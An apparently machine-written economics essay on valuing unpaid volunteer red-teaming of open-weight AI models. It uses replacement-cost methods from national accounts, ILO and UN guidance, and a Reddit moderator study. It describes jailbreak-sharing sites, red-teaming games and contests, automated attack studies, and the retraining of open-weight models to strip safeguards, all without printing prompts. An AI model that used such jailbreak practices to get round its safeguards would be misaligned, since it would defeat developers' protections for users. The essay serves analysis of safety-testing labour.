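# Replacement-cost valuation of volunteer red-teaming and safety testing of open-weight AI models

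## What volunteer testers of open-weight models do, and why their work has no price

Replacement-cost valuation values unpaid work at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. Statisticians have long used it for cooking, childcare and volunteer work for charities. In principle, they could also use it for the work of people who test the safety of freely downloadable AI models without pay and publish what they find, though nobody appears to have done so yet. Whether the method suits this work depends on what the testers do and on who, if anyone, pays them.

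### Models, safeguards and tests

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a network, and that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's performance. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and then run or alter. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude is closed, so people send it text over the internet without having access to the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that there are also intermediate arrangements, such as releasing weights only on certain conditions. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs a model in a product or service, such as a bank with a customer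 chatbot, whether or not it helped build the model.

Developers usually add safeguards to stop a model from causing harm. Some are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked.

Looking for jailbreaks is one form of red-teaming, which means probing a system as an adversary would, to find failures before they cause harm. The name comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in war games. The presumed enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI companies took it from them.

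A single jailbreak proves that a model can fail, but not how often it fails or whether a rival model fails less. Finding that out requires a safety evaluation, which is a systematic measurement of a model's dangerous abilities or failures, usually made by running the same tests in the same way on several models.

Practitioners disagree about what counts as red-teaming. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. One interviewee, a cybersecurity specialist, said his colleagues get "salty" when people apply the term to tests for fairness or transparency. This disagreement affects valuation because anyone who prices volunteers' hours at a wage must first choose an occupation, and penetration testers and content moderators are paid differently.

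### Four kinds of unpaid testing

Unpaid testing comes in four kinds: casual probing that people share online, organised public events, independent evaluations and benchmarks, and the maintenance of shared testing tools. Casual probing is the least organised. One place people shared it was JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could upload a prompt, which was posted after brief vetting, and logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't. They could change their votes at any time, so the tally served as a rough running test of each prompt. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its sample first appeared on the chat platform Discord.

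Many people try to get around chatbots' refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and found that 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 906 weekly users in their final sample, a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, which would be roughly one UK adult in eleven. But these people were using services such as ChatGPT, not downloaded models, and they gave reasons like curiosity, fun and wanting the information. Hardly any of this is useful safety testing, so a valuation needs a rule for excluding most attempts.

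Some casual probing takes place on community platforms, which give it a little more structure. One is *RedTeam Arena*, a game that LMSYS, the research group behind a well-known chatbot leaderboard, opened in September 2024 with a pseudonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny and an online community. Players try to persuade a model to say a target "bad word". The site rates players much as in chess, treating each round as a match between the player and a particular pairing of model and prompt, and ranks everyone on a leaderboard. Thousands of people were playing at launch. LMSYS described the platform as "not a bug bounty program" and promised to release the data after a short delay for disclosure. It also said that a model that is easily persuaded is not worse, only easier to control. On that view, a win does not necessarily reveal a flaw, which makes it hard to count wins as findings.

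Organised public events start with a specific question. In November 2024 IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, brought together specialists in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries to look for harmful stereotypes in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* lists these as SEA-LION, Aya, Llama and Claude; all but Claude have public weights. The specialists produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages, and in December more than 300 people from seven of the countries joined online, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports. The 2026 edition, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, focused on applications that leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

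Independent evaluations and benchmarks are slower, more technical work. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a red-teamer's instructions changes what the red-teamer finds. They prepared 45 sets of instructions, had an attacking model produce 100 attacks from each, and ran them all against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and those that defined the harm with fewer. For valuation, the number of attacks is a poor measure of the human labour behind them. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated. Other researchers build the tests themselves. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) covers the languages of Singapore, where earlier benchmarks checked for hate speech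 but not for how well models resist attacks.

Volunteers also maintain shared testing tools, which outsiders rarely notice. Feffer and colleagues took some of their attack code from HarmBench, a public toolkit that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. Somebody has to keep such a toolkit working as new models appear, answer bug reports and check other people's changes. LMSYS likewise published the code of its game and asked readers to report problems and send in improvements. An hour of this work might save a hundred testers an hour each, but it would count as only one hour on a timesheet.

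### Who gets paid, and for what

Plenty of people do similar work for money. Gillespie and colleagues describe a range of testers that starts with salaried staff on the red teams of large technology companies. Next come contractors, including several hundred untrained crowdworkers whom Anthropic enlisted early on and told to "make the AI behave badly". OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that arrangements like this tend to reward people with clout, job opportunities or free use of the model rather than money. The range ends with volunteers, such as the more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, who tried out the largest language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023.

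Cash rates vary about as much. Feffer and colleagues found payments ranging from $38 for a brief session in a Korean university study of stereotypes to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. Those professionals targeted computer systems rather than chatbots, so the implied rate of $200 an hour is a doubtful guide to what a jailbreaker would cost.

Bounty hunters and prize contestants are paid for results rather than hours. A bounty is a payment for a finding that meets set criteria, however long it took. According to Singh and colleagues, companies such as Google and Facebook had made bounties a normal way to pay outsiders for finding security flaws by the early 2010s. In the spring of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan ran a month-long prize contest against 22 unnamed models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes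 and $171,800 in prizes, or less than ten cents per attempt.

The word "volunteer" needs care because many events that attract volunteers also pay someone. In a prize contest, the effort that wins nothing is unpaid, and that is probably most of the effort. It is less clear who was unpaid in Singapore. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024), and their employers may well have been paying them that day. The people who joined online in December look more like volunteers in the ordinary sense.

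Academic evaluations raise a similar difficulty. Meta pays nothing when a professor tests a Llama model, but the professor draws a salary that the national accounts already include. Adding those hours to a total for volunteer work would count them twice. The total should include only work that no one pays for, which is much less than the work the model's developer gets free.

It is hard to judge how much less, since the written record leans towards paid work. Among the 38 human-run exercises in their review, Feffer and colleagues list twelve that offered money and only two that relied on other incentives. This is probably because an organiser with a budget is more likely to publish an account of the exercise than someone posting prompts in a chat room.

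Wages for paid red-teaming are not a reliable benchmark either. *Organization Matters* (2025) found that red-teaming inside companies often falls to students, recent graduates and women, people with little authority there. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites earlier research finding that content workers, a broader group, bear heavy emotional burdens without adequate pay. If employers underpay red-teamers, a replacement cost based on those wages will undervalue volunteers' work too.

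### What changes when the weights are public

Singh and colleagues break a typical red-teaming exercise into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that someone can fix the problem. The company that owns a closed model controls access to it and makes any fixes. Gillespie and colleagues note that organisers of volunteer events have to negotiate access, and that whether the company acts on the results depends on its goodwill. Feffer and colleagues emailed several companies for permission to test their models, got no reply, and left those models untested rather than breach the terms of service.

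A tester can download an open-weight model and probe it without opening an account or needing anyone's approval. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best then available. However, some open-weight models come with terms that forbid this kind of evaluation, which deter scrupulous testers even though they cannot physically stop anyone. Feffer and colleagues also skipped those models.

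Testers also supply their own machines, a cost that a wage doesn't include. Limited computing power can also affect the results. Feffer and colleagues ran compressed versions of some models because they were short of computing power, and they acknowledge that the compression may have weakened the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so volunteers have many more variants to test than employees of a closed developer, who have a short list of products.

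Volunteer testing leaves no central record. The operator of a closed service can log every conversation, but when someone tests a downloaded model at home, the only trace is what that person decides to post. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month. Nobody knows how many of those were for testing, so any estimate of hours has to start without that number.

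Most important for valuation, volunteer testers may have no equivalent of an employer. The owner of a closed model can repair it and keep the benefit, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version but cannot recall copies already in circulation. The benefit of a finding is spread among deployers, who each gain a little and can read the published result for free, so each has reason to let somebody else pay. There are exceptions, such as the contests at DEF CON in 2024 and for gpt-oss. Defenders of open release often argue, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes, that it lets more researchers audit the models and find their weaknesses together. This argument depends on the researchers' labour but leaves out its cost.

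### What a money value would measure

Volunteer testing usually has no price because nobody buys it. One can still assign it a value, but would need to specify what that value measures and for whom.

Suppose a nurse in Manila spends twenty hours of her evenings with a popular downloadable model, discovers that it gives dangerous advice about doses when she asks in Tagalog, and posts the evidence. There are four possible answers to what her work is worth. The first is her twenty hours multiplied by the wage of a hired tester, which is the cost of replacing her labour and would suit a statistician who wants to compare unpaid work with paid work. The second is what a developer with a bounty programme would pay for that particular finding, however long it took. The third is what the clinics and app makers that run the model would have had to spend without her result. The fourth is that no hired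 tester's wage can be used to value her work, because no testing firm would have thought to put a Tagalog-speaking nurse on the job.

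## The case for hours times a wage: how national accounts value volunteer work

Multiplying the Manila nurse's twenty hours by a wage gives a crude estimate of the value of her work, but under the rules countries use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), that value would be roughly zero.

### Why the main accounts show almost nothing

The System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard last revised in 2025, sets out the rules for national accounts. When an organisation gives its services away, there are no sales to measure, so accountants value its output at what it costs to run. Because volunteers add almost nothing to those costs, this method values their labour at "zero or near zero", according to the *Satellite Account on Non-profit and Related Institutions and Volunteer Work* (2018), a United Nations handbook written with researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

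When people volunteer directly rather than through an organisation, the accounts treat the goods they produce differently from the services they provide. If neighbours build a community hall without pay, the accounts include the building's value but leave out any unpaid childcare they later provide for one another in it. Unpaid services between households fall outside the "production boundary", the SNA's limit on what counts as production. The OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists volunteering among these excluded services, alongside cooking, cleaning and repairs. A nurse who tests a model at home and posts the result is doing work more like the childcare than the construction.

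Volunteers make up about 40% of the nonprofit workforce worldwide, according to the United Nations handbook, so national accounts miss a great deal of labour when they leave volunteers out. The International Labour Organization's *Manual on the measurement of volunteer work* (2011) points out that this gap also makes nonprofits look more efficient than they are, because productivity figures count only paid workers. By the same reasoning, a company whose model gets a thousand hours of free testing looks more productive than one that pays for the same tests.

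Pricing volunteers at the wage of a hired worker is also consistent with how national accounts treat free services provided by paid staff. A free school run by a charity, for example, adds its teachers' salaries to GDP, not an estimate of what the lessons are worth to pupils. The volunteer figure therefore has the same limits as the school's, since both measure what labour costs rather than how much good it does.

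National accounts already count some unpaid work indirectly. When a nonprofit sells something its volunteers helped make, the revenue presumably reflects their labour, so adding a wage for their hours would count it twice. The revenue of a company that sells a chatbot built on a volunteer-tested model may similarly reflect the volunteers' work.

### How the method works

The method has five steps: define volunteer work, count the hours, sort them by task, find a wage for each task, and multiply. In symbols,

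V = Σ (hᵢ × wᵢ)

where hᵢ is the number of hours that volunteers spend on task i, wᵢ is the hourly wage of someone hired to do that task, and the sum runs over all the tasks.

The ILO defines volunteer work as "unpaid non-compulsory work", meaning time that people give without pay to activities they do through an organisation or directly for others outside their own household. Playing the piano for one's own pleasure doesn't count as work, but playing it for nursing home residents does. Training and education don't count either, which would exclude a student who attacks a model only to learn how jailbreaks work. It is harder to say whether a hobbyist's evening of jailbreaking is more like playing the piano for pleasure or playing it for the residents.

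Volunteers still count as unpaid if they claim expenses, accept a meal or a symbolic gift worth less than the local wage, or gain skills, contacts and social standing. A tester who becomes well known for a clever jailbreak is therefore still a volunteer. But the ILO doesn't count people whose employers give them paid time off to take part, because it treats that time as a contribution from the company. This may rule out some of the specialists in Singapore.

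To measure volunteer hours, the ILO recommends adding a short set of questions to the labour force surveys that most countries already run. Interviewers ask about the previous four weeks and avoid the word "volunteering", because research in Canada and the United States found that some people who say they didn't volunteer will agree that they "helped". If people can't remember their total hours, interviewers ask how many times they did the activity and how long it took.

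These surveys are poorly suited to finding AI testers. The questionnaire in the United Nations handbook prompts respondents with examples of volunteer work, from picking up rubbish to serving on a school board. The question closest to model testing covers coaching, counselling, free medical or legal help, and gathering "information or scientific data". None of the examples mentions software or the internet. Sample size is a bigger problem. If 10,000 Americans seriously tested open-weight models, a purely illustrative figure, they would make up about one adult in 26,000. The US Current Population Survey covers around 60,000 households and might find four or five of them. Researchers who valued the work of volunteer moderators on Reddit used activity logs instead.

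Time-use surveys, in which people record what they did during a day, are the handbook's main alternative. Statisticians multiply the average time per person per day by the adult population and the number of days in the period, then divide by the hours in a full-time job over that period to get an equivalent number of workers. But someone who tests models for an hour a month averages two minutes a day, and published tables often merge all volunteer work into one category.

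Coders then assign each activity standard occupation and industry codes and look up the matching wage. They also record whether the volunteer worked through an organisation, which can determine whether the hours count. The handbook's account includes all direct volunteering, but it includes work through an organisation only if the organisation is independent of government. Because IMDA is a government authority, the account would exclude the 300 or so people who joined its challenge online, even though it would include somebody who ran the same prompts at home and posted the results.

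### Specialist and generalist wages

A specialist wage is the pay for the specific task in the relevant industry, if possible at the volunteer's level of skill. A generalist wage is an average across many jobs. The ILO recommends the specialist wage for all volunteers, but allows averages by industry, occupation or skill level where data are limited. If a country has no wage data, the last resort is to ask workers in the marketplace what they earn.

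The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) disagrees about direct volunteers. According to the United Nations handbook, UNECE's 2017 guide to valuing unpaid household services says that people who help on their own are likely to be less productive than specialists who work in an organisation. A specialist wage would then overvalue their time, because they would provide less, or worse, service per hour. UNECE therefore recommends a generalist wage for direct volunteers, and the handbook adopts the same split.

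In practice, the handbook's generalist wage for direct services is the typical pay in social work without accommodation or in personal services, a category that includes hairdressing, rather than a broad average. The accounts would value a security engineer's time at that wage if she tested models alone, but at a specialist's wage if a charity organised the same session. UNECE's assumption is reasonable for someone who fixes a neighbour's roof, but less obviously right for jailbreaking, where a volunteer at home may have the same skills and much the same equipment as a professional.

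The ILO addresses the productivity problem by classifying tasks more carefully. It tells coders not to assign a high skill level without clear justification, which makes a further discount less necessary. Other researchers keep the specialist wage and discount it. Abraham and Mackie, whom the ILO manual cites, multiply it by the volunteer's productivity relative to the specialist's, a factor usually between zero and one. Landefeld and colleagues took 25% off when they valued household production. The formula then becomes V = Σ (bᵢ × hᵢ × wᵢ), where bᵢ is the productivity factor, which nobody has measured for AI testing.

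To see how much the choice of wage matters, suppose volunteers spend 100 hours testing a model, 60 writing and running test scripts and 40 logging results and answering messages. The hours are invented and the wages are US averages for May 2008 from the ILO manual, so the totals illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of what such work would cost today.

| Approach | Hourly wage | Value of 100 hours |
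|---|---|---|
| Specialist, by task within social advocacy organisations | $26.01 for computing, $15.33 for office work | $2,174 |
| Specialist, by task across all industries | $35.82 for computing, $15.49 for office work | $2,769 |
| Generalist, average of all jobs | $20.32 | $2,032 |
| Generalist, average in child day care, a low-paid form of social work | $11.32 | $1,132 |

The highest total is nearly two and a half times the lowest for the same work. The specialist total also depends on which industry's wages are used. It is only 7% above the total based on the average of all jobs when the wages come from advocacy organisations, but 36% above it when they come from all industries. Advocacy groups pay computing staff less than other employers do, so a statistician who assigns the testers to that industry values their work at the lower rate. Taking 25% off the $2,769 would leave $2,077,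 only slightly above the generalist figure.

### Alternatives: the volunteer's own wage, and what users would pay

Statisticians could instead use opportunity cost, which is what the volunteer could have earned in the same time. If a surgeon and a student each spend an hour on the same prompt and find the same flaw, the surgeon's hour is then worth many times more. Some analysts assume that people would otherwise have spent the time on leisure, which makes both the wage and the value zero. Opportunity cost reflects what the volunteer gives up, so the ILO considers it the right measure of what volunteering is worth to the volunteer, but it is the wrong measure of the value of the work itself.

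Contingent valuation instead values a service by asking the people who benefit what they would pay for it. The United Nations handbook accepts it as a way to price services that an organisation gives away. Economists have used it most for the environment, often to value things that people care about but never use. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) describes a national survey conducted after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. It found that the median US household would make a single payment of about $33 to protect Prince William Sound from another spill on that scale, though most of those households would never go there. A similar survey could measure the value that people place on safer models they don't use, which wages would not measure.

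People's answers about what they would pay may be unreliable. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reports that people in controlled experiments tend to overstate what they would pay, though researchers haven't established by how much. Respondents may also misread the description of what is on offer or reject the whole scenario. Safety testing is harder to value this way because a clinic can't say what it would pay to learn of a dosing error until somebody describes the error, which gives the clinic the information for free.

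The ILO prefers replacement cost to opportunity cost because it thinks replacement cost comes closer to the value of volunteer work to the recipient, and so to society at large. It also cites a consensus among researchers. The practical advantages probably matter as much. Statistical offices already collect wages by occupation and industry, they can collect volunteer hours through a survey they already run, and countries that follow the same steps can compare their results.

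### What changed in the 2025 accounts

The 2025 revision did little to bring unpaid services into the main accounts. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) lists the exclusion of most production by households, for households, among the issues the revision left unresolved. The main change is in how the standard treats supplementary accounts. Statisticians had long used "satellite accounts" to cover what the main accounts leave out, and the UN's 2018 handbook explains how to build one. The new standard uses the terms "thematic accounts" and "extended accounts" instead, and a consultation report from the UN Statistics Division proposed a note telling readers that "satellite accounts" was the earlier name.

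The standard recommends extended accounts that value unpaid household services at the prices of comparable things people buy, but countries don't have to produce these accounts. In a presentation of the guidance behind this part of the revision, Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) explained that the guidance sets out a conceptual framework and that neither it nor the SNA makes anything mandatory. Papers for an expert committee at the UK Statistics Authority (2024) called it "a shame" that the draft chapter on well-being made no direct recommendations, and argued that this diluted the value of covering unpaid household work.

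The guidance includes two rules that would matter if statisticians applied them to model testing. One is the third-party criterion, which goes back to the economist Margaret Reid in 1934. It counts an activity as production if a person could pay somebody else to do it, so cooking qualifies but eating does not. Testing a model seems to qualify easily, unless the volunteer knows something that no hired tester would.

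Under the other rule, things people do on the side count as extra output only if they would normally need a separate service from the market. If the nurse had noticed the bad advice about doses while using the chatbot to draft a leaflet, rather than while testing it, her finding would be just as useful, but it would be hard to say which of her minutes to count.

### The US figure of $36.14 an hour

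Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits and foundations, publishes a ready-made figure for the United States. Its *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* (2026) values a volunteer hour at $36.14 for 2025, up 3.9% from the year before and based on preliminary wage data. This is a generalist wage, which applies one average rate to every volunteer task. A Canadian manual, SectorSource's *How to Assign a Monetary Value to Volunteer Contributions*, cites the figure when explaining this approach.

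Independent Sector's *Value of Volunteer Time* (2026) takes the average hourly earnings of private-sector workers, excluding farm workers and managers, and adds 15.3% for benefits such as employers' pension contributions. Benefits make up 31.4% of private-sector workers' total pay, and 48.8% of those benefits grow with each extra hour worked; multiplying the two percentages gives 15.3%. The published value implies an hourly wage of about $31.34 before benefits.

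There seems to be a mistake here. The 31.4% is a share of wages and benefits together, but Independent Sector adds the result to wages alone. As a share of wages, the same numbers give an increase of about 22% and an hourly value of just over $38. The difference is small compared with those in the worked example, but it would add up over millions of hours.

The figure also varies by place, from $17.99 in Puerto Rico to $54.77 in the District of Columbia. Nathan Dietz, research director at the University of Maryland's Do Good Institute, which produces the estimate with Independent Sector, attributes this to the cost of living and not to "the actual value that volunteers bring" in the institute's *NEW Value of Volunteer Time Jumps to $36.14* (2026). An online tester's findings are equally useful wherever the tester lives, so there is little reason to apply a local rate to them. The national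 figure can't simply be applied to testers in other countries either. Independent Sector knows of no equivalent estimates for other countries and says that its method would need adapting for each one.

Independent Sector says its hourly figure represents the cost of paying people to provide services and is most relevant to the workforce of a state or the whole country. It is not designed for special cases, such as a doctor who coaches children's baseball or a retired person who gives expert legal advice. Volunteers may also do a job less well than professionals would. Model testing has many special cases, but the figure values every hour at $36.14, whether a researcher spends it building a benchmark for an under-tested language or a teenager spends it getting a chatbot to swear.

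### When a replacement cost measures value

Many environmental economists have come to distrust a method similar to the one the ILO defends when it claims that replacement cost comes close to the value for the recipient. They have used it to value wetlands by estimating what it would cost to replace the services a wetland provides for free. The National Research Council advises using the method "with great caution if at all", arguing that the cost of a service does not measure what the service is worth to anyone.

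It allows an exception, as a last resort, if three conditions hold. The substitute must provide the same service, it must be the cheapest way to do so, and there must be substantial evidence that people would want the service if the substitute were the only way to get it. The Council credits these conditions to a 1978 article by the economists Leonard Shabman and Sandra Batie. An expanded version had appeared a year earlier as *Estimating the economic value of natural coastal wetlands* (Shabman and Batie, 1977).

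Shabman and Batie (1979), who usually get credit for the three tests, cite a 1971 book on water planning by Charles Howe for them in *Estimating the Economic Value of Coastal Wetlands*. Their version of the third test is stricter than the Council's because it requires evidence that society would demand the service "if its price were equal to the cost" of the cheapest alternative. Evidence that people want the service very much is not enough, since they may not want it at that price.

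Shabman and Batie criticized a 1974 study by Gosselink, Odum and Pope that valued tidal marshes partly by the cost of building treatment plants that clean water equally well. They raised three objections. Not every marsh cleans water to the standard of an advanced treatment plant. Some mixture of cheaper methods might do the job. And nobody had shown that the public would pay for water that clean, given how steeply the cost rises as more waste is removed. To illustrate the last point, they imagined a marsh that produces a ton of marine worms a year. If growing a ton of worms in a laboratory cost $100,000, the marsh would be worth $100,000 a year to society only if somebody was willing to pay that much for the worms.

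The conditions can be met, as they were when New York City decided to restore the Catskills watershed, which supplies its drinking water, after comparing the cost with that of a new filtration system. The National Research Council considers this an appropriate use of replacement cost. The city needed clean drinking water either way, so the demand was not in doubt.

As with the marine worms, some volunteer testing has a high replacement cost even though it is hard to imagine anyone paying it. A thousand hours spent getting a model to say a rude word would cost tens of thousands of dollars to replace at $36.14 an hour. The nurse's finding looks more like the Catskills case, since a clinic has an obvious reason to care about doses. But a developer might be able to replace her twenty hours of testing for much less than a tester's wages by translating a standard set of medical questions into Tagalog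 and running them automatically. That would lower her replacement cost only if the automated test caught the same error.

A statistician doesn't need evidence of demand to record how much labour goes into testing, just as national accounts record teachers' salaries regardless of the quality of the lessons. Anyone who uses the total to argue that the testing is worth that much to society, or that a government should spend that much to support it, does need that evidence.

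US accounting rules apply a similar test on a smaller scale. According to Independent Sector, a nonprofit can enter volunteer services in its financial statements only if they involve a specialised skill, and the general test is whether it would otherwise have bought them. A charity that had budgeted for a security firm and then found volunteers could pass, but the nurse worked alone, so there is no budget to check.

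## The Reddit study: pricing online volunteer work from activity logs

Surveys would find very few people who test AI models without pay, so counting their hours requires another source. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) faced a similar problem with Reddit's volunteer moderators and used activity logs instead. Their study is the closest thing to a worked precedent for valuing model testing.

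Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities on particular topics. Volunteer moderators run each community by setting its rules, approving or removing posts and banning troublemakers, while the company sells advertising alongside the conversations. Whenever a moderator uses Reddit's built-in tools, the site records the moderator's name, the time, the type of action and the post or person affected in a private log. Nobody can edit the log, and only that community's moderators can read it.

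The researchers therefore had to ask for access. They found 84 communities that already published their logs through a bot, but these leaned towards niche subjects such as cryptocurrency. They then wrote to 400 randomly chosen communities. Thirty-six agreed, and moderators from those brought in six more. After removing the bots' actions, the researchers had logs from all 126 communities of over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people, covering an average of 142 days.

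### From clicks to hours

A log entry shows when an action finished but not when it began, so Li and colleagues used the time since the same moderator's previous action as its duration. Suppose a moderator removes a comment, bans its author 12 seconds later and approves a post 28 seconds after that. The ban counts as 12 seconds of work and the approval as 28.

If the moderator then removes another comment at quarter past eight, the gap is longer than 60 seconds, so the method treats the removal as the start of a new streak. The first action in a streak and an action on its own have no usable starting time, so the method assigns each one this moderator's median time for that type of action. If her median for a removal is eight seconds, these four actions add up to 56 seconds of work in a quarter of an hour.

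The researchers tried limits of 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. They kept 60 because the median gap changed little at higher limits, which suggests that most actions take less than a minute.

The approach comes from Geiger and Halfaker's 2013 paper on Wikipedia, *Using Edit Sessions to Measure Participation in Wikipedia*. They examined the gaps between editors' changes and found three clusters, lasting minutes, days and months. A one-hour limit separated the first cluster from the second fairly well. They counted each isolated edit as 430 seconds, the average gap within a session, and estimated that people had spent 41 million hours on the English Wikipedia by April 2012. About 7 million of those hours, more than a sixth of the total, come from the allowance for isolated edits, which is an informed guess.

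The limit has to suit the task. Writing part of an encyclopedia article can take most of an hour, while removing spam takes seconds. For model testing, a 60-second limit might work for someone trying small variations on a prompt, but it would leave out nearly all the work of someone who spends an afternoon designing one.

The median Reddit moderator in the sample logged 10 seconds of work a day, and the mean was 68 seconds. The busiest tenth each logged between 3 and 40 minutes a day and together did 68% of the work. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022), a companion paper on the same logs, counts about 7,000 human actions a day, which works out to roughly nine seconds per action.

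### From 378 moderators to 21,522

To estimate hours for the whole site, the researchers needed a public proxy for the private logs. They chose "distinguished" comments, which a moderator posts with an official badge. They counted anyone who posted at least one between November 2020 and January 2021 as an active moderator. By this definition, Reddit had 21,522 active moderators. The sample included 378 of them, who had performed 97% of the logged human actions.

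Li and colleagues then used the 378 to fit a regression, a formula that predicted each person's daily moderating time from public information such as their badged comments, the age of their account and how busy their community was. A 1% increase in badged comments was associated with about 0.8% more time. They let this relationship vary between communities because the logs showed that it did. Applied to all 21,522 active moderators, the formula gave a total of 466 hours a day, or about 78 seconds each.

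To check this result, the researchers estimated how likely each moderator was to be in the sample, then averaged the measured times directly, giving more weight to those less likely to be included. This gave 80 seconds per person, with a 95% confidence interval of 359 to 611 hours a day for the whole site. The agreement is reassuring because the regression predicts the logarithm of time, and converting logarithms back into seconds can understate an average.

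The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the sample wasn't random. The median moderator in the sample posted 0.23 badged comments a day, compared with 0.1 for the site as a whole. The researchers adjusted for differences like this as far as public data allowed, but not for whatever made some teams willing to share their logs when most invited teams were not.

### The price of an hour

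US government statistics have no wage for content moderators, so Li and colleagues looked for a specialist wage on Upwork, a website where freelancers advertise their rates. They found 160 people offering moderation or community management, at anything from $3 to $160 an hour. The 31 in the United States had a median rate of $20. The calculation is then short:

466 hours × 365 days = 170,090 hours a year

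170,090 hours × $20 = $3.4 million a year

That was 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue of $120 million. The same hours at other wages give very different totals.

| Wage | Hourly rate | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork median, Philippines | $6 | $1.0 million |
| US federal minimum wage | $7.25 | $1.2 million |
| Upwork median, worldwide | $10 | $1.7 million |
| Minimum wage that campaigners want | $15 | $2.6 million |
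| Upwork median, United States | $20 | $3.4 million |
| Upwork mean, United States | $26 | $4.4 million |

The choice of wage affects the estimate more than the uncertainty in hours does. The highest total is more than four times the lowest, whereas the top of the confidence interval for hours is only 1.7 times the bottom. The Philippine rate is a realistic choice, since large American platforms already employ many moderators in the Philippines. A company that hired the cheapest freelancers on the list first would pay an average of $8 an hour, or $1.4 million a year.

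The Upwork rates are also asking prices, not what clients paid, and the headline figure is based on only 31 people. The researchers suspect the rates are too low, because research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another online piecework market, found that a dominant buyer pushes pay down.

The 2.8% is less informative than the dollar figure because it compares the value of work done in 2020 with revenue from 2019, and it changes with advertising sales. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts Reddit's revenue at $895 million in one recent quarter. If moderators' hours and the wage had stayed the same, the value of their work would now equal about 0.1% of annual revenue.

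### Why the estimate is a floor

Li and colleagues call their figure a minimum. The logs leave out answering messages from users, debating hard cases on outside chat platforms and building moderation bots. The study also excludes private communities.

The 60-second rule excludes other work. A moderator who reads an argument for ten minutes before removing one comment is credited only with the seconds a typical removal takes. Such reading seems routine. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators for *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, and most said they regularly leave the review queue to look into the surrounding conversation or a user's history.

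The logs also omit the time moderators spend waiting. *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* (Pringle, 2026) describes communities advertising for volunteers in particular time zones, often for about three hours a day. Someone who watches a community for three hours and removes four comments might log less than a minute. An employer would have to pay for all three hours, so the cost of hiring a replacement could be far higher than the logged time suggests.

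Moderators' own accounts suggest that the log-based lower bound is far below the time they actually spend. Of the 110 moderators Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed, 100 said they spent at least an hour a week on moderation, and 57 said at least six. The Reddit estimate averages nine minutes a week per active moderator. Even the busiest person in the logs averaged only 40 minutes a day, or under five hours a week, so more than half of the survey's respondents reported more time than the logs showed for anyone.

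Some of this gap comes from who answered the survey. Communities were found through forums where moderators seek advice, so the respondents were probably keener than most moderators. Respondents also counted their hours across all the communities they moderate, whereas the logs cover only the communities in the sample, and people may overestimate their own hours. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

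Counting only publicly visible actions would measure volunteer work less accurately than the logs do. In the companion paper, Li and colleagues sorted 64 types of action by how easily an outsider could detect them. For example, removing a comment leaves a visible gap in the conversation, but approving one leaves no trace. In the median community, 43% of human actions were practically invisible and only 23% were easy to see. Bots performed 73% of all actions, and their work was mostly visible. Anyone who counted removed comments would therefore credit volunteers with a lot of the bots' work and miss most of what the volunteers did. Counting published jailbreaks would distort estimates of volunteer model testing in the same way, since automated attacks can fill a dataset overnight while a person's failed attempts usually go unpublished.

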